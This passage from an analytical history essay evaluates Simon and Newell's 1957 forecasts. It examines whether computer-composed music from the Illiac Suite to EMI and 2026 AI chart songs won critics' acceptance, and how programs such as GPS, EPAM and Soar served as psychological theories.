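Ames, a composer who worked with computers, wrote in 1987 that computer-composed music had met with continuing and "often virulent" resistance. He complained that many critics judged it by standards unrelated to what its composers were attempting. The critics may well have been unfair, but Simon and Newell had forecast what critics would accept, so an unfair rejection counts against their forecast as much as a fair one.

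### Simon's listening test

In the 1994 interview, Stewart suggested to Simon that a verdict on music was "pretty subjective". Simon replied, "Not at all," and said he had played records of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was. They told him they found it aesthetically interesting, which he said "passed my test".

Hiding the origin of the music was a good idea, because Hiller's experience shows how strongly musicians could react to the mere fact that a chemist and a computer were involved. Simon's listeners had only the sound to go by. Simon's reply to Stewart also has some force. A musician's liking for a piece is subjective, but the answer that musician gave when asked about a recording is an objective fact, so anyone can test such a forecast by asking enough suitable people.

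The trouble is that Simon's account leaves out almost everything one would need to know about the answers:

- **The listeners:** "several" could mean three or ten, and he did not name them or say how he chose them. If they were friends or colleagues, they may have guessed why a computer scientist was playing them unfamiliar music.
- **The comparison:** he did not mention playing anything else. Had he mixed in a student's counterpoint exercise and a modern quartet by an established composer, the answers would have shown whether the computer's music was nearer to the one or the other.
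- **The question:** "interesting" is what polite people often say about music they don't much like, particularly if the person asking seems to hope for a favorable answer.
- **The record:** he described the test from memory in a few sentences and referred to no publication, so nobody can check what the musicians actually said or whether any of them disagreed.

Simon also chose the pieces, set the pass mark and announced the result for his own forecast. People tend to be generous when they judge their own work, and his other verdicts in that interview were also on the generous side, though I don't think he was being dishonest. Later researchers who tested computer music on listeners usually included music composed by people for comparison.

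He gave no date for the test either. David Rosenboom, a violinist who recorded the piece, writes on his page *Quartet No. 4 for Strings "Illiac Suite"* that it came out on a commercial album in 1967. If Simon used that album, he held the test in the forecast's final year or later, though he might have obtained a copy of the private recording from 1956. The date may not matter much, because on one natural reading of the forecast, the computer had to write the music within the ten years but the critics could take longer to accept it.

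A more serious problem is that the test was easier than the forecast. Simon told Stewart that he had predicted "music of aesthetic interest", but the published forecast was of music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Using professional musicians instead of critics as judges matters little, since they know at least as much about music. Replacing "considerable" value with "interest" matters much more, because a listener can find a piece interesting for an odd harmony, or be curious about how it was made, and never want to hear it again. Acceptance also suggests that critics in general agree, and a handful of private opinions falls well short of that.

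Simon told Stewart, "I didn't say it had to be great music," and he was right. He and Newell had forecast music of considerable value, which plenty of music has without being great, so the forecast did not fail merely because no computer of 1967 wrote a masterpiece. Earlier in the interview, Simon had complained that people always ask whether a computer can equal Mozart. He thought this was the wrong test, because we would call lesser composers creative geniuses if Mozart had never lived. But Simon's musicians, as far as he reported their answers, said only that the music was interesting, which falls well short of considerable value.

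The other difficulty is that Simon said in the 1957 address, which Conversable Economist reprints, that "a competent judge" had found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. He used almost the same words for his musicians' verdict in 1994. By that later standard, he would have been forecasting something he had just reported as fact.

Simon could have answered that one judge was not enough and that he had expected wider agreement. He would then have been predicting that opinion of an existing machine's music would improve. That reading is possible but odd, because he was telling his audience how rapidly the machines were improving. More likely, he had expected computers to compose better music than the ILLIAC's, and by 1994 had forgotten how much better he had expected it to be.

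On the strict reading, the forecast failed in November 1967, because there is no evidence that critics accepted computer music, and what Hiller and Ames wrote about its reception suggests that they did not. On the lenient reading, with musicians in place of critics and "interesting" in place of "considerable", the *Computer Cantata* fulfilled the forecast several years early. That success is worth less than the one with SAM's lemma, because the *Illiac Suite* had already met the lenient standard for music in 1956, before the banquet. SAM's lemma at least settled a question that no computer had settled by then.

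## Computer-composed music after 1967

The music forecast, as Simon and Newell published it, had failed by November 1967, although the *Illiac Suite* had already passed the easier test that Simon later described. Simon and Newell forecast that critics would credit a computer's music with considerable aesthetic value. Whether that has happened since is a separate question from whether listeners enjoy such music or can tell it from a person's, though people often confuse the three.

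Music can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Listeners may be unable to tell whether a student or a machine wrote a dull counterpoint exercise, and a song can please millions of people while critics despise it. Most of the evidence since 1967 concerns whether listeners can tell computer-composed music from human-composed music. There is much less evidence about critics' opinions, and most of it is unfavorable.

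### How David Cope's program recombined old music

David Cope (1941–2025), a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote the best-known composing program of the late twentieth century. He recalled in Radiolab's *Musical DNA* (2010) that in 1980 he had a commission for an opera, had already spent the money, and could not find a reason to compose the first note. In 1981 he began a program, which he called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), to write music in his own style. Cope explained in *Facing the Music* (1999) that he knew his own music too intimately to define its style, so he turned to composers such as Bach and Mozart.

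Cope's first program followed rules, as Hiller and Isaacson's had. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, it wrote correct but lifeless chorales, at the level of a C student in the second year of college. Cope then had the program cut up existing pieces and assemble the fragments in a new order.

The idea is much older than computers. In a dice game attributed to Mozart, the players throw two dice for each of sixteen measures and look up the total in a table. Two dice have eleven possible totals, so the game can produce 11<sup>16</sup> pieces, or about 46 quadrillion. They all sound acceptable because the composer wrote the alternatives to be interchangeable. Mozart did not write his sonatas that way, and when Cope shuffled the beats of two of them at random, he got gibberish.

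Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, described in 1991 how the program avoided this. It first looked for what he called signatures, short patterns that recur in several works by the same composer. To find them, it compared the distances between successive notes instead of the notes themselves. Cope's example is a pair of neighboring measures from a Mozart sonata:

| Measure | Notes | Distances in half steps |
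|---|---|---|
| First | C, C, B, C, E, C♯, D | 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 |
| Second | (rest), D, C♯, D, F, D♯, E | 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1 |

The measures share fewer than half their pitches, but each interval in one is within a half step of the corresponding interval in the other. If the program is set to allow a difference of that size, it treats the two as versions of one pattern. A stricter setting would miss real signatures, and a looser one would pick up patterns unrelated to the composer. Signatures were found to be two or more beats long and mostly near the ends of phrases. The program kept them whole and in their original places.

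It then labeled the other fragments by their harmonic function. In C major, for instance, C is the home chord and G leads back to it. The program then took the order of functions from one of the original works, filled each place with a fragment of the right function, and shifted the fragments up or down so that the melody ran smoothly across the joins. Cope had adapted this method from programs that build sentences out of stored phrases.

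Cope himself contributed considerably to the music. He prescribed the form of a Mozart movement he printed as a specimen, and the key was random. *But is it Mozart?*, a 1997 column in The Independent, reports that he admitted using his own judgment to pick the likeliest version of a piece and making a finishing tweak. When members of a music theorists' mailing list argued in 2002 that Cope was the real composer, he replied that he credited the scores to himself "with Experiments in Musical Intelligence". Da Silva's thesis reprints the exchange.

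EMI still wrote the music by the standard applied to the *Illiac Suite*, since it chose most of the notes. But Cope selected from the output by ear, which Hiller and Isaacson did not do, so EMI's published pieces are better than its average work.

### The listening trials

The best-known trial took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. Johnson (1997) reported in *Music by the numbers* that the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. Larson said he found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

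This anecdote is weak evidence. Johnson gives no vote count, so the margin may have been narrow. Matching the three composers to the three pieces at random would also produce this result one time in six.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who presided over the Oregon contest, repeated the experiment many times in lectures. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he writes that about two-thirds of an audience usually picked the real Bach. Sophisticated listeners were sometimes among those who got it wrong. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought that EMI's imitation of a Chopin mazurka was by Chopin and that the real Chopin mazurka was by the computer.

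Cope held such votes too. At one of his talks, 27 people tried to pick out the real Bach from three excerpts. Ten chose correctly, ten chose the program's piece, and seven chose one by a human imitator. Random guessing would have given each piece about nine votes.

These trials show that EMI's short pieces could often pass for the work of a great composer. Longer pieces were less convincing, because the program was better at joining neighboring fragments than at planning. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him, but that twenty or thirty seconds made no sense and resembled random lines from a Keats sonnet.

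Hofstadter had asked the Eastman teachers which mazurka was genuine, not how good either was, so their answers do not show that they thought EMI's mazurka as valuable as Chopin's. People recognize a composer largely by mannerisms, which EMI took directly from the composer's own works. Cope himself told Johnson that EMI produced "beautiful music but maybe not profound music".

### What critics made of Cope's programs

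Critics who knew they were hearing a computer's music mostly disliked it. In *Facing the Music*, Cope quotes Jim Aiken, who found the usual Mozartean phrases and cadences in the right places but concluded that "it was bad Mozart". Aiken added that no program could ever produce good Mozart, and Cope accuses him of judging future pieces before hearing them. The accusation is fair about Aiken's prediction, but he had listened to the tape he called bad.

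In 1989 a local reviewer condemned a concert of music by Cope's program EMI two weeks before it took place. After live performances, Stephen Smoliar gave much of the credit to the players. Cope then recorded an album on a mechanical piano so that people could hear exactly what the program had composed, and Jason Vantomme complained that it lacked human expression. Cope concluded that the program could never succeed with such critics, but Smoliar and Vantomme had made different complaints, and neither of them had made it impossible for the program to succeed.

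Cope's next program, Emily Howell, was meant to have its own style. He gave it a phrase, it returned another, and he accepted or rejected the result, building up a piece this way. Its first album came out in 2010, and The Observer's *David Cope* (2010) reports that critics largely ignored it. Fiona Maddocks, the paper's classical music critic, listened to clips online, had to resist pressing "cancel", and judged the music "not a crime, but nor is it art". A review of ten samples on Slipped Disc (2009), the blog of the critic Norman Lebrecht, called them "aesthetically null and void".

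The *Slipped Disc* reviewer also admitted immense relief at this conclusion. Someone who hopes so strongly that a piece will be bad is not an ideal judge of it, but anyone can check the complaint that the samples were pastiches of Rachmaninov, Debussy and others. New Music USA's *Emily Doesn’t Care If You Listen* (2011) found very little critical analysis of either program outside research on artificial intelligence.

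In 2012 the London Symphony Orchestra recorded music by Iamus, a computer at the University of Málaga that composed without a human collaborator. The critic Tom Service wrote that one of its pieces ought to raise questions about the integrity of composition. The piece is therefore interesting for the questions it raises, but Service's remark does not credit it with aesthetic value.

### The opera *Cradle Falling*

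The best candidate for fulfilling the forecast is *Cradle Falling*, the opera that had given Cope his composer's block. Once EMI worked, he fed it his own music and then finished the opera, an hour-long work for soprano and chamber orchestra. The University of Richmond performed it in 1989. A page on Cope's website, also titled *Cradle Falling*, quotes two newspaper reviews of 1 December. Francis Church of the *Richmond News Leader* praised the score as most moving and wrote that the opera "unquestionably is a modern masterpiece". John McKay of the *Richmond Times-Dispatch* was also enthusiastic, but mostly about the performance.

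"Masterpiece" is stronger praise than the forecast required, and it came from a professional critic. But it is unclear how much of the opera the computer wrote. UC Santa Cruz says that Cope finished the commission with the program's help, without specifying how much it contributed. Cope told Radiolab that the opera "was written in about 10 days" once he had put in his own music, and in Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* he says it took about two days. Few composers could write an hour of music for voice and orchestra in either time, so the program probably supplied a large part of the notes. But Cope also says in *Algorithmic Music* that EMI's output made him notice how much he had borrowed from the composer György Ligeti, and that he changed his style to hide it, so some of what Church admired was presumably Cope's revision.

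Neither quotation mentions a computer. If the reviewers didn't know about EMI, their reviews were close to a blind test of a work that the composer had not presented as an experiment. Their praise is even more impressive if they did know. Either way, one critic's praise of one score, in an extract the composer selected, is weak evidence that critics accepted computer music.

### Systems that learn from recordings

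Suno and Udio, the best-known music generators of the 2020s, turn a written request into a finished recording, with lyrics and singing if the user wants them. Such systems learn from a large collection of recordings, without being given rules of counterpoint or a list of harmonic functions.

A first program compresses each recording into a long sequence of codes, each standing for a tiny slice of sound. A neural network then practices predicting the next code from the codes before it and from a description of the music. Whenever it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers slightly. After enough practice, the network can give a probability for every possible next code, and so for a whole sequence c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>, c<sub>3</sub> and so on:

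P(sequence | text) = P(c<sub>1</sub> | text) × P(c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, text) × P(c<sub>3</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>, text) × …

The system composes by drawing one code at a time from these probabilities and converting the codes back into sound. Other systems start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until music is left.

A modern network, unlike the Markov chains in the *Illiac Suite*, can take account of thousands of earlier codes, which is why a chorus can return after a verse. It does not store fragments and paste them together, as EMI did, but it can still reproduce something close to a recording it learned from.

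Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, tested whether listeners could tell AI-generated songs from human ones. The AI songs were made by Suno users and shared on Reddit. The human songs came from a 2019 collection by independent artists, which predates Suno. Each listener heard four untitled pairs of one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and two came from a set of ten pairs that sounded alike according to software. A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, checked that listeners were paying attention.

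In June and July 2025, 653 people logged in, and 308 of them passed the checks. In 57 percent of their answers, they named one song of the pair as the AI song. In the rest, they said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they could not decide. The shares below count only the answers that named one song.

| Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 53% |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, songs with lyrics only | 75% |
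| All | 60% |

The 53 percent for random pairs is no better than guessing, given the number of answers. Listeners did better when the songs were alike, perhaps because fewer differences in style distracted them from the voice and sound quality. Across all answers, they correctly picked out the AI song only about a third of the time.

The experiment was carefully designed, but the result for random pairs depends on just five AI songs, one for each of five genres. Some of the Reddit songs had lyrics by people or began from a recording that a person had uploaded, so the collection was not purely machine-made. Musicians did better, which is more relevant to the forecast because it suggests that critics might recognize AI songs that the public cannot. Other things equal, the odds of a correct answer were about three and a half times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten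 years as for people with less than a year's experience.

Figueiredo and colleagues did not ask how good the songs were, but they mention a study by Grötschla and others in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists. The AI songs were generated from descriptions of the human ones. According to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), researchers also often ask listeners to rate overall quality, creativity, melody, harmony and rhythm. A high score would show that ordinary listeners like the music, but none of these trials asked a panel of critics Simon and Newell's question.

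### Chart entries and their reviews in 2026

By 2026 AI-made songs had reached large audiences. The first to enter the Hot 100, the main American singles chart, was apparently "Rubberz", released by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) described it that August as "a genuinely terrible synthpop pastiche". That is one reviewer's opinion, but it shows that a song can chart without pleasing critics.

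In South Korea, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached number one on the streaming service Melon on 13 November 2026 and stayed there for at least a week. It had come out in June and spread as background music for short videos. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that two producers used Suno for the vocals, while people planned, wrote and edited the song. Even if critics praised it, the song would not fulfil the forecast that a computer would write music, because people wrote it and the computer sang it.

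The music industry has mostly tried to keep such songs out of the charts. Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reported in July that the largest record companies wanted a worldwide ban. Australia's recording industry association decided to remove AI-generated tracks from its charts in August (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*). *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (Hypebot, 2026), a guest article, pointed out that the new rules cover AI recordings but not AI-assisted writing. A song composed by a computer and sung by a person could therefore enter a chart and earn good reviews without anyone recognizing it as evidence for the forecast.

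### Whether the composer matters to the value

Some people would say no experiment that hides the composer from listeners could settle the matter, because the value of music depends partly on who made it and why. Hofstadter feels this strongly, having always taken music as a message from one soul to another. When EMI's mazurka moved him, he feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. On his view, a listener moved by EMI has made a kind of mistake by responding to a message that nobody sent.

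Cope replies that the notes only trigger feelings the listener already has, and that a sunset is beautiful although no person made it. The comparison works for beauty but less well for other qualities critics look for in a composition, such as wit or courage, which seem to require somebody who meant something. According to Pacific Standard, well-known performers gave Cope a more practical objection, that EMI's pieces weren't special enough to play because the program could always produce more.

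The forecast concerns what critics accept, so one can score it by reading what they wrote, without settling this dispute. Hofstadter's argument is still relevant as an explanation of why critics might keep refusing to accept computer-composed music.

Signed reviews and blind tests measure different things. Pacific Standard tells of a chemistry professor who heard a piece by Emily Howell at a concert in Santa Cruz, where the program notes didn't mention that the composer was software. He called it one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later, at a lecture by Cope, he heard a recording of the same concert and said that the music had no heart or soul and that he could tell immediately that a computer had composed it. The story comes from Cope and concerns one man, so it can't show how common the reaction is. An experiment could measure that by playing the same recordings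 to two randomly assigned groups of critics and telling only one group about the computer.

A blind test shows what critics think of the sound when they don't know where the music came from. "Accepted by critics" fits signed reviews better, because critics express acceptance in public and normally know whose music they are reviewing. But Simon hid the composer's identity in his own test, so he evidently thought a blind test was fair.

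### Possible dates of fulfillment

| What one requires | First date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners mistake short pieces for human work (not forecast) | October 1997 at the latest | The Oregon contest |
| Listeners do no better than guessing with whole songs (not forecast) | Summer 2025 at the latest | Random pairs in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment |
| A song reaches a mass audience (not forecast) | 2025 at the latest | Millions of streams for AI-only projects such as The Velvet Sundown |
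| A critic highly praises music written partly by a computer | December 1989 | Church's review of *Cradle Falling* |
| Critics judging blind find considerable value | None | No suitable panel among these trials |
| Critics generally credit a computer's music with considerable value | None by December 2026 | Mostly hostile or indifferent reviews |

The 1989 date is 22 years after the deadline, and accepting it means counting one critic as "critics" and a collaboration as a computer's own work. Either concession is reasonable alone, but together they leave little of the forecast. As published, the forecast had still not come true in December 2026. It is the only 1957 forecast examined so far that remains unfulfilled on a strict reading, even though computers had been composing music before Simon made it.

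## What it means for a psychological theory to be a program

Simon and Newell's fourth forecast, about psychological theories, concerns what psychologists would accept as an explanation, unlike the chess, theorem and music forecasts, which concern things a machine might do. It was based on the idea that a program which solves a problem by the same steps as a person is a theory of how that person thinks.

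### Programs and equations

A physicist's theory of the planets is a set of equations. From the planets' present positions and speeds, the equations give their positions a moment later, and an astronomer who repeats the calculation often enough can predict an eclipse. A program can do the same for things that are not quantities. If s stands for everything in a system's memory at one step, and i for whatever reaches it from outside, the program is a rule F such that

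s<sub>t+1</sub> = F(s<sub>t</sub>, i<sub>t</sub>)

If s describes what a person knows and wants while working on a problem, then F is a theory of that person's thinking, and running the program shows what the theory predicts.

Newell and colleagues took this position in 1958, writing that a program is no more an analogy to behavior than a differential equation is to the electrical circuit it describes. They were not comparing relays with nerve cells, and they thought people could have written such programs even if computers had never existed. The machine only works out the predictions, which a person could do by hand, but much more slowly.

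Simon still held this view decades later. After Gigerenzer and Goldstein subtitled a paper on the mind as computer "Birth of a Metaphor", he wrote to them that he did not regard the idea as a metaphor. He said that programs are systems of differential equations and have the same claim to be theories as the equations of physics. "Difference equations" would be more exact, because a digital computer runs in discrete steps. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had argued that scientists often turn their tools into theories, and that Simon had done so with the computer. He largely agreed, which was consistent with his view because the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. He added that only people who were already wondering how to describe humans as information processors could have seen the computer's use.

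This view of theories set a new standard for explanation. An explanation of how people solve problems must itself be able to solve problems, as Ohlsson (2012) puts it in *The Problems with Problem Solving*. Earlier theories could not. The Gestalt psychologists, for example, held that people solve a hard problem by restructuring their view of it, but they did not explain how a bad view turns into a better one, so a programmer could not have coded their theory.

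### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist met this standard, but according to *In Pursuit of Mind*, recordings of people working on logic problems showed that they choose their steps with more regard to the goal than the program did. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Its main method, means-ends analysis, has five elements:

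- **State:** the situation at present.
- **Goal:** the situation to be reached.
- **Difference:** a respect in which the state falls short of the goal.
- **Operator:** an action that changes the state.
- **Subgoal:** a situation in which a chosen operator can be applied.

*In Pursuit of Mind* illustrates the method with a trip from an office at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh to another in Menlo Park, California. The table shows the complete example.

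| State | Goal | Difference | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the Pittsburgh office | Menlo Park | More than 2,000 miles | Fly | Blocked: no ticket, and not at the airport |
| In the office, no ticket | Have a ticket (subgoal) | No ticket | Buy one | Done |
| In the office, with a ticket | Pittsburgh airport (subgoal) | Some 20 miles | Take a cab | Blocked: not at the curb |
| In the office, with a ticket | The curb (subgoal of the subgoal) | A few yards | Walk | Done; the cab and then the flight become possible |
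| At the San Francisco airport | Menlo Park | Some 20 miles | Take a cab | Done |

GPS first picks an operator that would reduce a given difference, then checks whether the operator can be applied. Flying is therefore the first choice for a traveler in an office, even though the plane has to be boarded elsewhere. When an operator can't be applied, the program treats the obstacle as a new problem and tries to solve it by the same method.

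The method was general, but a programmer had to supply the states and operators for each kind of task. GPS also needed a table of which operators reduce which differences. Ohlsson points out that this table is awkward in a theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems, because they cannot have learned it from experience with those problems.

### Matching a program to a person's words

A right answer and the time it took reveal little about the steps in between. Newell and Simon therefore asked people to think aloud while they worked, and analyzed the transcripts, which psychologists call protocols. Ohlsson describes the full procedure, which has four stages:

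1. From the subject's words, work out which facts, goals and moves the subject is considering. Newell and Simon called this the problem space.
2. Cut the transcript into short utterances and translate each into a move in that space, which gives the subject's path.
3. Find what the situations in which the subject made the same move have in common, and write a rule that links the situation to the move.
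4. Turn the rules into a program, run it, and compare its path with the subject's.

Because the GPS program already existed, researchers could compare its printed record of goals and operators directly with a transcript. Newell and Simon published such a comparison in 1961, for one student working on the opening part of one logic problem. The student had to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)", using a list of permitted rules.

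He first considered a rule that keeps one half of an "and" expression and drops the other. He rejected it because the target contained both P and Q, and each half had only one of them. GPS tried the same rule and abandoned it for the same reason. He and GPS then turned to a rule that works on pairs of "or" expressions. Since the halves contained "implies", they first set about changing "implies" to "or", a subgoal like getting to the airport.

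GPS also differed from the student. It tried the two halves one after the other, while he dismissed both in a single remark. He later realized that he should have changed only one "implies" and went back to correct it, but GPS could not reconsider a step in hindsight. The two records agree on the order of the main steps, though this is a judgment made by reading them side by side, and a few minutes of one student's work is little evidence about people in general.

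The most thorough comparison concerns a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, their account of the theory as it stood in 1970, note that there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. At five a minute, trying them all would take about 50 days, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They do it by working on whichever column leaves the fewest possibilities:

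1. In the right-hand column 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry.
2. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. E must therefore be 9, with 1 carried in, because 0 is taken.
3. R is odd, because it comes from L + L + 1. The left-hand column makes it greater than 5. Since 9 is taken, R is 7.
4. A + A, with a carry, gives 9, so A is 4. L + L + 1 must then be 17, so L is 8, and the left-hand column makes G equal to 1.
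5. Only 2, 3 and 6 remain, and they fit only if N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

Simon and Newell reported that people who solve the puzzle fill in the letters in roughly this order. They took this as evidence that people work on one thing at a time with a small short-term memory. But the puzzle largely determines the order, so a program quite unlike a person might follow it too. Simon and Newell partly conceded this when they wrote that such behavior reveals a great deal about the task and only a little about the system performing it.

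They relied on protocols for finer evidence. In their 1972 book, also called *Human Problem Solving*, they analyze one person's 20-minute protocol for this puzzle over 95 pages. Ohlsson considers the analysis as thorough an explanation of a single piece of problem solving as anyone could wish for.

The subjects' behavior on the puzzle did not favor GPS, however. *In Pursuit of Mind* reports that many of their choices depended on something they had noticed in the current situation, not simply on how it differed from the goal. Newell and Simon found it more natural to describe such choices with separate if-then rules, called productions. By 1970 they regarded means-ends analysis, which had been central to their theory for a decade, as a special case.

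### EPAM and the memorizing of lists

EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a program by Simon's student Edward Feigenbaum, simulated rote learning. Psychologists had long asked people to memorize lists of nonsense syllables, and had found that errors were few at the ends of a list and most frequent just past the middle. In *A Theory of the Serial Position Effect*, Feigenbaum and Simon (1961) derived the shape of this error curve from three assumptions: the learner takes in one item at a time, averaging k seconds each; immediate memory holds very little; and the learner starts from anchor points, such as the ends of the list.

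A list of six syllables shows how this produces the curve. Suppose the learner begins with the first two syllables, and after that always learns the next one from the front or the last one remaining at the back, with equal chances. The average place of each syllable in the order of learning is then:

| Syllable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the order of learning | 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

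The learner keeps making mistakes on a syllable until it is learned, so the fourth and fifth syllables, which are learned last, cause the most errors. Feigenbaum and Simon obtained their predictions in two ways, from the program and from a simple mathematical model. The predictions therefore succeeded because of the assumptions, which a psychologist could have stated without writing a program.

EPAM also explained a kind of forgetting. It sorted syllables through a growing network of tests on their letters, and stored only as much of each answer as it needed to find it again. If JIR was the only syllable it had stored that began with J, the cue "J" was enough. After it learned JUK, the same cue could lead to the wrong syllable. Feigenbaum and Simon (1961), in *Forgetting in an Association Memory*, stress that the program never destroys anything it has stored. It forgets because later learning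 cuts off access to what it learned before. This is a better argument for programs as theories than the error curve, because the forgetting follows from how the program learns, without a separate process of decay.

### Objections to programs as theories

Simon and Newell accepted that a program may produce a person's answers by quite different means. They compared matching the answers to predicting that a magician will pull a rabbit from a hat, which is not the same as knowing how the trick works. They also admitted that the claim that the Logic Theorist matched human processes had rested on "slender evidence". To address this, they compared the program's steps with the person's, as well as the answers.

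In chess, for example, De Groot found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, return to the position on the board, and start again. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and switching among them. Both methods can find a checkmate, but they examine positions in different orders, and the players' spoken thoughts fit the first method. Simon and Newell explained this by people's short-term memory, which is too small to hold such a list. Evidence of this kind can rule out many programs, but it cannot distinguish between two that differ only in what happens between one spoken thought and the next.

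A second difficulty is that every program contains details that nobody intends as part of the theory. Newell and colleagues said that many details of the Logic Theorist need not correspond to anything in people, since they had chosen its basic operations partly for convenience. But they were inconsistent about which details to ignore. Before its first proof, the program spent about twenty seconds computing descriptions of the axioms, to save time later. They treated this pause as similar to human "set", a state of readiness for a task. If a program's makers decide afterward which details belong to the theory, they can keep only the ones that resemble human behavior.

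They could reply that physicists' programs also contain irrelevant details, such as rounding errors, which nobody attributes to the planets. But physicists state their equations separately from the code, so everyone can tell which details belong to the theory. The citation for Newell and Simon's Turing Award, printed with their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), refers to programs "embodying these theories". This wording is safer than Simon's because it allows a program to contain more than the theory.

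A theory written as a program can also take on features of the computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon's recollection that, because computers run their processes one at a time, it was natural to assume that people do too, and to build EPAM that way. The assumption may still be true, but its origin is a reason to look for evidence from people.

Behaviorist psychologists distrusted the transcripts because people report their own thinking unreliably. Newell and colleagues replied that thinking aloud is behavior, just like circling an answer on a test. The subject says what comes to mind while working and does not have to explain it. This answers the charge that the researchers relied on introspection, but Ohlsson notes that analysts still have to fill in steps the subject never mentioned, and sometimes cannot tell what prompted a move.

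An analyst who expects to find GPS in a transcript may fill its gaps with steps that GPS would take. One safeguard would be to let a machine do the analysis. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) described a program that inferred a subject's changing knowledge from the words of a transcript. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, the program was somewhat competent at letter puzzles, but its successor never became useful.

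Ohlsson, who used the method himself, thinks its most damaging problem was that it yields a separate model for each person and each task. In his example, a puzzle about the order of colored blocks in a tower, some people picture the whole tower and read off the answer, while others eliminate the blocks one at a time. A psychologist can average two people's solution times but not their strategies. Each protocol could also take 10 to 30 hours to analyze, after which the researcher knew only how one person had solved one problem. Ohlsson concludes that fitting programs this closely to individuals means fitting them to largely meaningless variation.

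Newell and Simon's first answer was GPS, since every strategy might be a case of one general method. GPS failed as a theory of people in general. James Greeno found in 1974 that it gave a poor account of how people solve the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals crossing a river in a small boat. People built the solution from short runs of forward moves, without a stack of subgoals. Newell and Simon's second answer was to look for what people have in common in the system that carries out their strategies, whatever those are.

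### Newell's twenty questions and Soar

At a symposium in Pittsburgh, Newell made a similar complaint about experimental psychology as a whole. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) called the papers he had just heard a sample of the best current work, but said that half of him was "half distressed and half confused". Psychologists would discover a phenomenon and then try to settle an either-or question about it by experiment, such as whether people search their memory for several things at once or one after another. Each experiment might be excellent, but the answers did not combine into an account of the mind.

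Newell suggested building complete models of how people carry out a task, studying one complex task from every side, or writing a single program for many tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) says the third suggestion preoccupied him afterward. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, he thought psychologists already had enough data to determine much of the mind's structure if they considered it all together. A programmer who has only one task to explain can adjust the program's details until they fit. If the same program must also memorize lists and solve letter puzzles, an adjustment that improves the fit for one task may worsen it for another.

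Such a program needs a fixed part and a part that changes with learning. Newell called the fixed part the architecture and compared it to a computer's hardware. In Soar, the architecture he developed from the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, the changing part consists of if-then rules. One might be "If two digits in a column are known, work out the third". At each step Soar compares its rules with the current situation, and the rules that match propose or rank operators. If they do not settle which operator to use, Soar is at an impasse and automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve it. When Soar resolves the impasse, it stores the result as a new rule and can avoid the same impasse next time.

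Soar deals with the problem of one model per person by putting the differences among people into the rules. It also answers the objection about details more clearly, because the architecture is the theory and the rules are what a particular person has learned. But because the rules can be almost anything, a programmer can make Soar imitate many behaviors, including some that no person would show. A good match on one task is therefore evidence for the architecture only if the architecture helped produce it.

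Simon did not follow Newell in this and continued with separate programs such as EPAM, which covered a good range of behavior but was not meant as a model of the whole mind. He later argued that one could win at twenty questions after all. They remained friends and, according to *In Pursuit of Mind*, differed over which approach would be most productive. Programs of either kind would count toward their forecast.

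### Theories in ordinary language

Simon and Newell meant something fairly definite by the forecast's clause about qualitative statements. Newell and colleagues distinguished two ways of testing a program. They could check its exact predictions, such as which theorems a person will fail to prove, or they could look for features shared by the programs of different people or of one person on different tasks. They chose the second in 1958 because psychologists' data on problem solving were too rough for the first.

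Simon and Newell's 1970 account consists largely of statements in English about the characteristics of programs, so it exactly satisfies the forecast's clause on qualitative statements. They propose, for instance, that people represent a task as a problem space, and that the structure of this space determines which programs they can use to search it. They describe the account as a translation from programming languages into ordinary language that has probably lost some subtlety.

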